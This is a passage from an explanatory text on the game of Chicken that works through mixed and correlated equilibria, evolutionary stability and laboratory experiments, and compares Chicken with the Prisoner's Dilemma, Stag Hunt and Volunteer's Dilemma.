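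In a symmetric game, players at least have an incentive to adjust in the right direction. If the crash payoff falls to −15 and both players still dare 40% of the time, the expected payoff is −0.6 from daring and 5.4 from yielding, so each player has a strong reason to dare less. That reason would disappear if the opponent dared only 10% of the time.

### When only one player has more to lose

Suppose now that the crash payoff falls to −15 for player 1 and stays at 0 for player 2. Most people would expect player 1 to become more cautious. In the mixed equilibrium player 1 doesn't change at all, because player 1's rate depends on player 2's payoffs, which are the same as before. Player 2 has to change, since player 1 now needs a yielding rate of 90% to be indifferent. The new equilibrium is

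- player 1 yields 60% of the time and expects 6.6
- player 2 yields 90% of the time and expects 5.4.

The players crash in 4% of meetings. Player 1 dares alone in 36% and player 2 in only 6%, so the player with more to lose comes out ahead this way six times as often. Player 1 has gained 1.2 points from becoming more vulnerable.

This is hard to believe as a prediction, and harder still when we ask how the players would reach the new equilibrium. If they start from the old one, where player 2 dares 40% of the time, player 1 now strictly prefers to yield because the crash payoff is −15. If player 2 notices that player 1 is yielding more often, player 2's best response is to dare. Both changes lead away from the new mixed equilibrium and towards the pure equilibrium in which player 1 yields and gets 3 while player 2 dares and gets 9. The vulnerable player loses, as common sense would suggest.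 The mixed equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because neither player could gain by deviating alone, but player 1's ordinary caution wouldn't bring the players there.

### Rapoport and Chammah's experiment

A single observed rate of yielding is a weak test of these predictions. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* reports that about half of choices in one-round experiments on Chicken are cooperative. The mixed equilibrium predicts exactly half only when a = b, so whether that figure supports it depends on the payoffs. A more informative test is to change one payoff and check whether the rate of yielding changes in the predicted direction.

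In 1966, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had participants play five versions of Chicken that differed only in the crash payoff, which ranged from −3 in the mildest version to −40 in the most dangerous. The more dangerous the version, the larger b was, and so the more yielding the mixed equilibrium predicts.

Santa-Barbara reports that players yielded least at an intermediate penalty for crashing and more at the mildest and harshest penalties. The equilibrium predicts that yielding rises with the penalty, and the results match that direction only from the middle of the range upwards. Santa-Barbara gives no percentages, so it is unclear how deep the dip was or how far the rates were from b/(a + b).

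Santa-Barbara suggests that at an intermediate penalty, each player feels safe going for the largest payoff because they assume the other will surely avoid the risk. At the highest penalty, the risk is too great for anyone to rely on this assumption. Santa-Barbara's explanation for the mild penalty, that it is too small to deter daring, is less convincing, because players should then have dared most at that penalty, and they dared more at the intermediate one. Perhaps players facing a mild penalty yielded because they expected their opponents to dare.

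The points also may not have captured what the players wanted. In the drivers' contest, staying on course is impressive because it is dangerous. If participants felt something similar, a larger penalty would have made winning more valuable as well as making crashing worse. Both a and b would then have grown, and the equilibrium rate of yielding could have moved either way. This might reconcile the mixed equilibrium with the results, but it assumes a preference that the experiment didn't measure.

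One-sided outcomes also became more common at the penalty where players yielded least. If two players yield independently, and more than half the time, any fall in yielding towards one half produces more one-sided outcomes. In the running example, one player dares alone in 18% of meetings when each yields 90% of the time, and in 48% when each yields 60% of the time. The increase therefore needn't be a sign, as Santa-Barbara reads it, that some players tried to get in first while others were willing to appease them.

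Another comparison by Rapoport and Chammah is harder to reconcile with independent choices. They compared several Chicken games with several Prisoner's Dilemmas, varying P but keeping the ratios among T, R and S the same. Players yielded more often in Chicken, but mutual yielding was almost equally common in both. Nearly all the additional yielding replaced mutual daring with outcomes in which only one player yielded. If players choose independently, mutual yielding should become more common as they yield more often. In the running example, the whole benefit of a worse crash comes from mutual yielding, which rises from 36% of meetings to 81% when P falls from 0 to −15.

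Participants played more than 200 rounds with the same partner, and most of the difference between the two games appeared in the first 200. Because the partner stayed the same, a player could respond to the partner's last move, or dare in one round to frighten the partner in later ones. The mixed equilibrium of a single round assumes that players do neither. The results therefore count against using that equilibrium to predict how a pair will behave over many rounds, but they are weaker evidence about strangers who meet once.

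## How failure in Chicken differs from failure in other social dilemmas

Rapoport and Chammah's players yielded more often in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both players yielded at the same time about equally often in the two games. Getting people to yield and getting them to yield at the same time seem to be separate problems, and other social dilemmas help to distinguish them.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

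- R > P, so both players prefer mutual yielding to mutual daring
- R > S, so a player who yields wants the other to yield too
- 2R > T + S, so mutual yielding beats an even chance of daring alone or yielding alone
- T > R, which they call *greed*, or P > S, which they call *fear*, or both.

The two possible reasons to dare are greed, because the other player might yield, and fear, because the other player might dare too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as the difference T − R and fear as the difference P − S, rather than as emotions. In the running example greed is 2 and fear is −3, so Chicken has greed but no fear. Dread of the crash doesn't count as fear in this sense because it is a reason to yield.

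The third condition is a strict version of the test for whether mutual yielding is efficient, so it excludes the running example with T = 12. It also excludes all standard Hawk-Dove and snowdrift games, because the two sides of the test are equal in those games. Iyer and Killingback's broader definition includes all of these games.

### Greed, fear or both

Changing one number turns the running example into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If mutual daring pays 4 instead of 0, the game has fear as well as greed:

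| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | 4, 4 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Daring is now better against a yielder (9 rather than 7) and against a darer (4 rather than 3). The only equilibrium is mutual daring, at 4 each, although both players would prefer mutual yielding, at 7 each.

Lowering T from 9 to 6 as well removes the greed but leaves the fear, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch hares alone but must work together to catch a stag. Yielding corresponds to hunting the stag.

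| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 6 | 7, 7 |

Here the best response is to do the same as the other player, so mutual yielding and mutual daring are both equilibria. A player does better by yielding whenever the other is more likely than not to yield. (With T = 6 and P = 0 there would be neither greed nor fear. Both players would simply yield.)

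Bornstein and Gilula (2003) apply the same distinction to conflicts between groups. Groups compete purely out of fear in their assurance game (also called the Stag Hunt) and purely out of greed in their game of Chicken.

However, payoff differences don't fully explain people's choices. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff leaves greed, fear and the equilibria unchanged, but it can turn gains into losses. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, asked 603 people online for a single hypothetical choice in each of the three games. In Chicken, 91% yielded when the crash was the only outcome that brought a loss, and 49% when daring alone was the only outcome that brought a gain. The pattern reversed in the Stag Hunt, where 74% yielded when yielding alone was the only outcome that brought a loss, and 87% when mutual yielding was the only outcome that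 brought a gain. People seem to choose whichever action could avoid a loss, so the measured rate of yielding depends partly on where the experimenter sets zero on the payoff scale.

### A quarrel without a cooperative outcome

In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. To dare is to go to one's own favourite, and to yield is to go to the other's. Lowering R from 7 to 0 in the running example gives the textbook version:

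| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

*A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* gives the payoff order as S > T > R > P. This is the same kind of game with the action names swapped, except that the players also care who takes which action when their actions differ.

Battle of the Sexes has the same pure equilibria as Chicken, and the players also disagree over which one to play. But if both give way, they spend the evening apart, so they have no reason to protect mutual concession. A coin flip between the two equilibria gives each player an expected payoff of 6, the most that both can get.

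Failing to coordinate in Battle of the Sexes also hurts players more than in Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields 25% of the time, they fail to meet 62.5% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2.25. That is less than the 3 a player gets by losing the dispute. In Chicken, the loser also gets 3, but the mixed equilibrium gives each player 5.4, so a player who expects to lose has more reason to leave the dispute unsettled.

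### Two ways to fail in Chicken

Players in Chicken can fail in two ways. As in Battle of the Sexes, they disagree about who should yield, and if they don't settle this, they can crash, which is a coordination failure. If they agree that one of them will yield, they avoid the crash but still miss mutual yielding. Greed causes this cooperation failure, because each player gains by not yielding when the other yields.

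Suppose each driver thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will yield. Daring then has an expected payoff of 6.3 and yielding 5.8, so both dare and they crash. Greed gave them a motive to dare, but they crashed because each misjudged the other. Either would have yielded if they had known the other was going to dare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who both defect may have predicted each other perfectly, and better information wouldn't help them.

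Now suppose each driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will yield. Yielding has an expected payoff of 5 and daring 4.5, so both yield and get 7 each. This looks like cooperation, but it happens because both have misjudged each other again, this time by being too pessimistic. Each would have dared if they had known the other would yield. Some researchers count only outcomes where exactly one driver yields as coordination in Chicken, which makes this a coordination failure too, although it pays both players more than the coin flip would.

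In a peaceful one-sided outcome, by contrast, one player expects to win, the other expects to lose, and both are right, so they have coordinated successfully. The outcome is a failure only compared with mutual yielding, which the loser still prefers and which both players would have chosen before they knew their roles.

Preventing crashes and getting both players to yield require different solutions. A coin flip that both players can see prevents every crash, but only by assigning one player to dare and the other to yield each time. Mutual yielding requires something to offset the 2 points that each player could gain by daring.

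### Trust, fear and remedies

The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games as models of international crises in *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (1971). In both, a government needs others to believe what it says about its intentions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snyder argued, this means building trust, and in Chicken it means creating fear. (Fear here has its everyday meaning: the other side must be afraid that the government won't back down.)

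The payoffs support the second half of this contrast more clearly than the first. Suppose player 1 becomes confident that player 2 will yield 80% of the time. In the Stag Hunt above, yielding is better than daring by 0.6 points, so trust alone is enough to make player 1 yield. In Chicken, daring is better by 1 point, so trust makes player 1 more aggressive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, daring is better by 1.8 points, and trust helps only if something else restrains greed, such as the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

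In both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of more than 2 points for daring makes yielding always the best choice. Smaller fines affect the two games differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of less than 1 point changes nothing, because daring is still the best response to either move. A fine between 1 and 2 points removes the fear but not the greed, which turns the game into Chicken. In Chicken, even a small fine helps in the mixed equilibrium. With a fine of 1 point, the players yield 80% of the time rather than 60%, and each expects 6.2 points rather than 5.4, fines included.

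Compensating players who yield alone can remove their fear of doing so. In the Stag Hunt, raising S from 3 to 5 makes yielding the best choice whatever the other player does. The same change turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, because the greed remains. Chicken has no such fear to remove, though compensation still makes yielding alone less painful. A binding agreement that both players will yield works in all three games because it takes away the option of daring.

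Talking is a weaker remedy. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared it in a laboratory with seeing an opponent's previous action. Students played ten rounds of each game, with a different opponent each round. Their Chicken had T = 80, R = 70, S = 50 and P = 40. In some sessions, one member of each pair, chosen at random, sent a non-binding message about what they intended to do. In others, one member saw what the other had done in the previous round. A control group got no information.

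Both kinds of information raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 22% to about 40%. In the Stag Hunt, messages raised the share of pairs who chose the same action from 51% to 84%. The shares for Chicken, worked out from the reported rates of yielding and of one-sided outcomes, are

| | Both yield | One dares alone | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 30% | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| Messages | 29.75% | 53.25% | 17% |
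| Previous action shown | 41.5% | 43.75% | 14.75% |

Messages replaced some crashes with one-sided outcomes but left the rate of mutual yielding unchanged, so they helped only with the coordination failure. Showing players previous actions reduced crashes and also increased mutual yielding. The statistical tests are consistent with this interpretation, since one-sided outcomes rose significantly with messages and individual yielding rose significantly when players saw previous actions.

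Duffy and Feltovich expected messages to be less believable in Chicken than in their Stag Hunt. A player who threatens to dare, and is believed, does best to carry out the threat. But even a player who plans to yield wants the other to yield, so anyone might send the threat. Messages were truthful 89% of the time in the Stag Hunt and 54% in Chicken, where players carried out only 43% of their threats to dare.

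The players weren't very good at creating fear, either. Those who received a threat yielded 30% of the time, against 62% for those who received a promise to yield, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-interested players would do the reverse if the messages were informative at all. Players also yielded about as often to opponents who had just dared (58%) as to those who had just yielded (60%). Snyder's contrast describes what a player in Chicken would like to achieve, but a one-line message on a screen may not be enough to achieve it.

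### When one volunteer is enough

With more than two players, the question of who yields gets harder. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit for the whole group. Each of N players gets b if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. (As in the snowdrift game, b is the benefit, not the difference S − P.)

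With two players, volunteering corresponds to yielding. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, S = b − c and P = 0, so this is a limiting case of Chicken with R = S. A second volunteer incurs the full cost c without reducing the first one's cost. Mutual yielding is therefore wasteful, and the players' only problem is to settle on one volunteer.

There are N pure equilibria, each with a different person volunteering. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player stays out with some probability q that leaves the others indifferent. Volunteering gives b − c for certain. Staying out gives b unless all N − 1 others stay out too, which has probability q^(N−1). The two are equal when

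b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody volunteers when all N players stay out, which has probability

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, the results are

| Players | Each volunteers | Nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

A larger group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. For any one player, the chance that everyone else stays out is c/b, here 25%, however large the group. But each player becomes less likely to volunteer as N grows, so the chance that nobody volunteers rises toward 25%.

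In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, each player expects only b − c, the benefit minus the cost of volunteering, which is the same as from volunteering every time. In ordinary Chicken, the mixed equilibrium pays more than S because a player who yields does better when the other player yields too. In the volunteer's dilemma R = S, so that gain disappears.

Diekmann connected the game with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, when they studied why bystanders fail to help. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, the chance of having no volunteer did not rise with group size. A modest amount of extra volunteering is enough to make that prediction fail. If each of ten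 players volunteered 25% of the time rather than 14%, only 6% of cases would have no volunteer.

### Chicken between groups

Group conflicts may be dangerous for reasons beyond the number of people involved. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1997) models conflicts such as wars and strikes as a game in which a group wins if it competes while the other group yields. All members of the winning group share the benefits, such as territory or higher wages. Players face one game of Chicken within their own group and another against the other group.

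The experiment compared this game, with two teams of two, to ordinary two-person Chicken and to four-person Chicken without teams. Participants played repeatedly, and before each round they could signal whether they intended to cooperate. Bornstein and colleagues found considerably less cooperation between the teams than in either other game.

The four-person game is the more informative comparison because it has as many players as the team game and a coordination problem of the same size. Bornstein and colleagues therefore attribute most of the extra competition to the structure of the team game. One possible reason is that yielding to the other team also deprives one's teammate of the prize, so a player who wants to be generous to that teammate has a reason to dare.

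## Why anyone would randomise: individuals, beliefs and populations

In the mixed equilibrium of the running example, each player dares 40% of the time. As long as the other player does this, a player's expected payoff is 5.4 however often they dare. Daring exactly 40% of the time only makes the other player indifferent between daring and swerving, so it is hard to see why a self-interested player would take care to do it.

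People sometimes randomise on purpose, but Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, argue that the mixed equilibrium doesn't capture their motive. Tax authorities audit at random and want taxpayers to know it, because the risk of an audit changes how taxpayers behave. The authorities therefore care how often they audit, whereas a player in the mixed equilibrium is indifferent to how often they dare.

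Randomising is also less safe than yielding. A player's *security level* is the highest payoff they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In the running example it is 3, which a player secures by always yielding. The equilibrium mixture guarantees only 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

| | Opponent always dares | Opponent yields 60% of the time | Opponent always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yield** | 3 | 5.4 | 7 |
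| **Equilibrium mixture** | 1.8 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| **Always dare** | 0 | 5.4 | 9 |

The mixture is never the only best choice. Always yielding is better if the opponent yields less than 60% of the time, and always daring is better if the opponent yields more often.

### Identical players and their beliefs

One defence of the mixture is that it works as common advice to identical players. Suppose that two strangers are about to play Chicken once, nothing distinguishes them, and an adviser has to tell both the same thing. If the advice is simply to yield, or simply to dare, a player who expects the other to follow it does best by doing the opposite. Daring 40% of the time is the only advice that neither player would gain by ignoring.

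Neither player would lose by ignoring the advice, though, so symmetry shows which advice is consistent but not why anyone would follow it. The argument also fails if something distinguishes the players. If one driver reached the crossroads first, the adviser could tell that driver to go and the other to stop.

Osborne and Rubinstein also discuss an interpretation in which nobody randomises. Each player picks an action, and the 40% is the opponent's belief about how likely that player is to dare. It then makes sense that player 1's rate depends on player 2's payoffs, because the rate describes player 2's uncertainty. If player 2 thought player 1 would dare with probability 30%, player 2 would dare. Player 1 could work this out and would yield for certain, so the belief would be wrong.

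This interpretation predicts very little. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, it implies only that each player chooses a best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In Chicken both actions are best responses to those beliefs, so any of the four outcomes could occur, and players need not dare in 40% of actual meetings.

### Harsanyi's purification

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation, called *purification*, that does predict frequencies. As *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) summarises it, players choose pure strategies based on small quirks in their own preferences, and their choices look random to others who can't see the quirks.

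Suppose that yielding costs each player a small extra amount t, perhaps for loss of face. Each player knows only their own t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. (Someone with a negative t rather enjoys being gracious.) Against an opponent who yields with probability y, a player expects

- from yielding: 3 + 4y − t
- from daring: 9y.

The player therefore yields if t is below 3 − 5y. The chance of this is (3 − 5y + 0.1)/0.2, and in a symmetric equilibrium it must equal y, which gives y = 3.1/5.2, or about 59.6%. If t instead ranges from −A to A, the same steps give

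y = (3 + A)/(5 + 2A),

which approaches the 60% of the mixed equilibrium as A shrinks towards zero.

Players with t below about 0.02 yield and the rest dare. Almost all players strictly prefer their own action, so the original objection no longer applies. Harsanyi's result covers mixed equilibria in finite games generally, apart from special cases such as some models of communication in which everyone knows the sender's preferences.

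However, the players' beliefs have to be very accurate. When t is never larger than 0.1, a player who thinks the opponent yields more than 62% of the time will dare whatever their t, and one who thinks the figure is below 58% will yield. Purification explains why players would act on accurate beliefs, but not how players form those beliefs. It also leaves both pure equilibria in place, so it gives no reason to expect the mixed one instead.

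### Shares of a population

The probabilities can also describe a population. Suppose that 40% of its members always dare, 60% always yield, and they meet at random. Both types then earn an average payoff of 5.4. Yee (2018) notes in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* that a population whose members all randomise produces the same mixture. But when types are fixed, nobody needs to randomise or know anyone's payoffs.

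Osborne and Rubinstein caution that this interpretation needs an account of the forces that keep the population at these shares. Biologists use the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which is a strategy that a few mutants can't displace once everyone else uses it. Write u(x, m) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy m. Then x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, either

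- u(x, x) > u(m, x), or
- u(x, x) = u(m, x) and u(x, m) > u(m, m).

While mutants are rare, almost every opponent uses x, so each strategy's success depends mostly on how well it does against x. If the two do equally well against x, the rare meetings with mutants determine which does better overall.

Neither pure strategy passes this test in the running example, because the best response to each is the other. Against the equilibrium mixture, every strategy gets 5.4, so the second condition decides. Take a mutant who yields with probability m. The mixture gets 1.8 + 6m against this mutant, and two such mutants get 12m − 5m² from each other. The difference is

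1.8 + 6m − (12m − 5m²) = 5(m − 0.6)²,

which is positive for every m except 0.6. The mixture is therefore evolutionarily stable. Mutants who always yield get 7 from each other, but the mixture gets 7.8 from them, so they die out even though a population made up entirely of them would be better off.

The *replicator dynamics* describe how the shares change over time. The share of each type grows at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population average. If y is the share who yield, then

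dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3 − 5y).

When y is 55%, yielding has an average payoff of 5.2 and daring 4.95, so the share of yielders grows. When y is 65%, daring has the higher payoff and the share shrinks. Unless the population starts with only one type, the share settles at 60%. The same is true of any process in which the action with the higher payoff becomes more common, including imitation and many kinds of learning.

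### Two populations

The mixture is no longer stable when members of one population meet only members of another. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) gives the example of buyers and sellers bargaining over the price of a house, where each side can insist on a better price or accept a worse one.

With the payoffs of the running example, suppose that 60% of each group initially yield, but then a few buyers switch to daring, so that only 55% of buyers yield. In a single population this change would correct itself. Here, however, these buyers meet sellers, who respond by yielding more. Once more than 60% of sellers yield, daring gives buyers a higher payoff than yielding, so still more of them dare. The groups move apart until all buyers dare and all sellers yield. If the sellers had become more aggressive first, the roles would be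 reversed.

Any difference between the groups grows in this way, so almost every starting point leads to a pure equilibrium. Nobody crashes any more, but one group gets 9 at every meeting and the other gets 3.

### Owners and intruders

Members of a single population can also avoid crashes if they can see a difference between their roles. Suppose two animals meet at a territory that one of them already owns, and each is the owner half the time. The rule "dare if you own it, yield if you don't" gives everyone who follows it an average of 6, the same as the coin flip.

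When everyone follows the rule, every meeting ends in a pure equilibrium, so a mutant who breaks the rule does worse. Followers of the rule can now invade a population that plays the old mixture. They do as well against the mixture as it does against itself, but they get 6 against each other, while the mixture gets only 4.8 against them. Yee points out that evolutionary stability depends on which strategies are available.

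The reverse rule, under which intruders dare and owners yield, is stable for the same reasons and gives the same payoff. Yee's model doesn't include it. The model's only alternatives to deferring to owners are always daring and always yielding, and deferring to owners is the only stable strategy of the three as long as players have some chance of owning property. In practice, as Yee suggests, owners probably value their property more than intruders do and defend it better, which would favour deferring to owners. The reverse rule would also make property change hands at every challenge.

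Yee recounts an experiment by Larry Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males occupy hilltops to wait for females. Intruders usually retreat after a brief contest. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its days off. After a couple of weeks, both behaved as owners. When Gilbert released them together, they fought for many minutes and seriously injured each other. He concluded that males normally defer to whoever was there first, not to whoever is stronger. He never published the study because a virus wiped out his butterflies before he finished.

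### Oprea, Henwood and Friedman's experiment

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested whether people mix when they are matched within one population, and whether one population dares and the other swerves when they are matched across two. Their game had T = 15, R = 9, S = 3 and P = 0. In its mixed equilibrium, each player dares two times in three and has an expected payoff of 5. They made the pure equilibria very unequal, paying 15 to one player and 3 to the other, to give half the participants a strong reason to resist them.

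They ran eight sessions with undergraduates, twelve in each session except one, which had ten. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The computer chose each participant's starting action at random, and participants could then switch as often as they liked. Participants earned points continuously, at a rate that depended on their own action and on how many opponents were daring at that moment.

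For ten periods, participants faced everyone else in the session. For the other ten, the computer split them into two equal groups, and each participant faced only members of the other group. Half the sessions used the reverse order. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody told the participants which one was in use, and nothing on the display made it obvious.

The table compares predictions with estimates for the end of a period. The average payoffs follow from the reported efficiency. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

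| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who dare | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in daring between the groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Average payoff | 5 | 4.9 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

(In the one-population periods the groups had no meaning, and the predicted gap of 21 points is what chance alone would produce.)

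The one-population results match the mixed equilibrium closely. The share of participants who dared reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there, although everyone would have earned 9 if all had yielded. At any moment only about 60% of participants were using the better-paid action, because the two actions paid almost the same. This near-indifference was the basis of the original objection, but it didn't stop the population from settling at the predicted share.

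Participants also tended to specialise in one action rather than switch at the equilibrium rate. This fits the fixed-types interpretation, and perhaps Harsanyi's, better than the idea that individuals deliberately randomise.

With two populations, the groups separated clearly but not completely. On average, one person in the daring group and one or two in the yielding group departed from the equilibrium. Oprea and colleagues note that the yielding group had less to lose by doing so. At the pure equilibrium, switching loses a yielder 3 points and a darer 6. Daring also jumped at the start of these periods and declined after 10 or 15 seconds, a pattern they interpret as short-lived vendettas.

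Which group ended up daring depended partly on chance. In some periods the random starting actions put one group clearly above the equilibrium rate of daring and the other clearly below it. When the group above that rate had also dared in the previous period, it dared again in 17 of 19 cases. When the other group was above it, the previous pattern returned in only 9 of 20.

In most real settings, people meet members of both their own group and other groups. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) used the same payoffs with 144 participants and varied the share of each person's payoff that came from the other group. In theory, the mixture is stable as long as this share is below one half, because meetings within a group reduce a difference between the groups and meetings across groups increase it. At shares of 40%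 or less, the groups' rates of daring never differed by more than 13 points, while at 100% they differed by 93 on average. At 60%, the groups separated clearly in only three of the six sessions.

### When people see only a few encounters

Buyers and sellers of houses can't follow the behaviour of a whole group, as the participants in these experiments could on their screens. Arigapudi and colleagues doubt that these traders end up at a pure equilibrium, because the two sides usually divide the gains fairly equally and negotiations often fail.

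In one version of the model, newcomers see a small sample of the other side's past choices and choose the best response to it. Suppose that almost all buyers dare, almost all sellers yield, and daring is the better choice only if more than 90% of opponents yield. A new buyer who samples five sellers and sees one of them dare will yield. Such errors can spread until some members of each group dare and others yield, even when play starts very close to a pure equilibrium. This requires that enough people rely on very small samples, that others have somewhat larger ones, and that the payoffs clearly favour one action. If everyone has the same sample size, and it is at least two, one group still ends up daring and the other yielding from almost any starting point.

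The number of rounds may also matter. Oprea and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Friedman in which two populations played only 10 to 16 rounds. The populations came within one player of a pure equilibrium in 14% of cases and stayed close to the mixed equilibrium in 81%.

### When one population is stronger

If two similar groups struggle to settle who will yield, a difference in strength might help, or might make the weaker group more resentful. Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq (2024) tested this in *Beyond Hawks and Doves* with 432 participants in Bologna. Groups of four "Red" and four "Blue" players met in random pairs for 15 rounds. Each participant played five of these 15-round blocks, in a new group each time. Players chose a number from 0, the most aggressive, to 10, the most yielding. The table shows the payoffs for the two extreme choices.

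| | Equal strength | Strong player, weak player |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| First dares, second yields | 76, 24 | 87, 13 |
| First yields, second dares | 24, 76 | 35, 65 |
| Both yield | 50, 50 | 57, 43 |

Pairs coordinated more easily when their strengths were unequal. By the last round, an estimated 45.8% of unequal pairs reached a pure equilibrium, compared with 24.2% of equal pairs. Realised payoffs were also higher overall and less unequal, because the strong players usually gave way. They yielded more than the weak players in 96.7% of groups.

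The mixed equilibrium would have suggested the opposite. If we keep only the two extreme choices, the strong player dares 71% of the time in that equilibrium and the weak player 51%, since each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs. The results fit ordinary caution much better. When the opponent dares, a strong player loses 29 points by daring too and a weak player only 9, so weak players risk less by being aggressive.

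Fairness may also have contributed. The equilibrium in which the strong player yields divides the points 35 to 65, which is much more equal than the 87 to 13 split in the other. Lower risk for the weak player and a fairer division both favour this equilibrium, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that inequality would help if the more equal equilibrium favoured the stronger side.

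## Shared signals: how correlated play avoids the crash

Owners and intruders avoid crashes because each can see which role they are in. Two drivers who reach a crossroads at the same moment may have no such difference to go by, but a traffic light can provide one. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver getting green half the time. Nobody has to enforce the signal, because both outcomes in which one driver goes and the other stops are pure equilibria.

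This light is the coin flip, which gives each driver an average payoff of 6 in the running example but never leads both to yield. If both lights turned red and the drivers could see this, each would want to drive on. But if each driver can see only their own light, a red light might mean that the other driver has green, which is a good reason to stop.

### Private recommendations

In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1974) showed how players can use such signals. In his device, chance picks one of three signals with equal probability. Duffy and Feltovich apply it to the running example, calling the signals X, Y and Z. Player 1 learns only whether the signal is X, and dares only if it is. Player 2 learns only whether it is Z, and dares only if it is. Both therefore yield when the signal is Y. Each player's expected payoff is (9 + 7 +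 3)/3 = 6⅓, which is higher than with the coin flip.

A *correlated equilibrium* is a rule for drawing private recommendations that each player wants to follow if the other does. A mediator could draw one of the four outcomes, with probabilities that both players know, and tell each player only their own move. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines the idea in this form. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the two players' recommendations are independent.

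To find the correlated equilibria of the running example, let m be the probability that both players yield, d₁ that only player 1 dares, d₂ that only player 2 dares, and c that they crash.

Suppose the mediator tells player 1 to yield. The mediator has then told player 2 either to yield too (probability m) or to dare (probability d₂). Player 1 would gain 2 points by daring in the first case and lose 3 in the second, so player 1 obeys if 3d₂ ≥ 2m. If the mediator tells player 1 to dare, player 1 would lose 2 points by yielding when player 2 yields and gain 3 when player 2 dares, so player 1 obeys if 2d₁ ≥ 3c. Player 2's conditions are the same with the roles swapped.

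| | Obeys "yield" if | Obeys "dare" if |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3d₂ ≥ 2m | 2d₁ ≥ 3c |
| **Player 2** | 3d₁ ≥ 2m | 2d₂ ≥ 3c |

The 2 and 3 are the differences a = T − R and b = S − P that determined the mixed equilibrium. Any four probabilities that satisfy all the conditions and add up to 1 are a correlated equilibrium. Aumann's device, with m, d₁ and d₂ at one third each, satisfies the conditions as strict inequalities.

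### Taking the crash out of the mixed equilibrium

In the mixed equilibrium, m is 36%, d₁ and d₂ are 24% each, and c is 16%. Each player is indifferent between the two actions, so all four conditions hold with equality (3 × 0.24 = 2 × 0.36, and 2 × 0.24 = 3 × 0.16).

Removing the crash and scaling up the other three probabilities to sum to 1 gives mutual yielding a probability of 0.36/0.84 = 3/7 and each pure equilibrium a probability of 0.24/0.84 = 2/7.

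The result is still a correlated equilibrium. For a player told to yield nothing has changed, since a crash happens only when the mediator tells both players to dare. The other player still yields 60% of the time, so yielding is still as good as daring. For a player told to dare, things have improved. There used to be a 40% chance that the other would dare as well, and now there is none. Each player expects

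(3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 2 × 3)/7 = 45/7 = 6 3/7.

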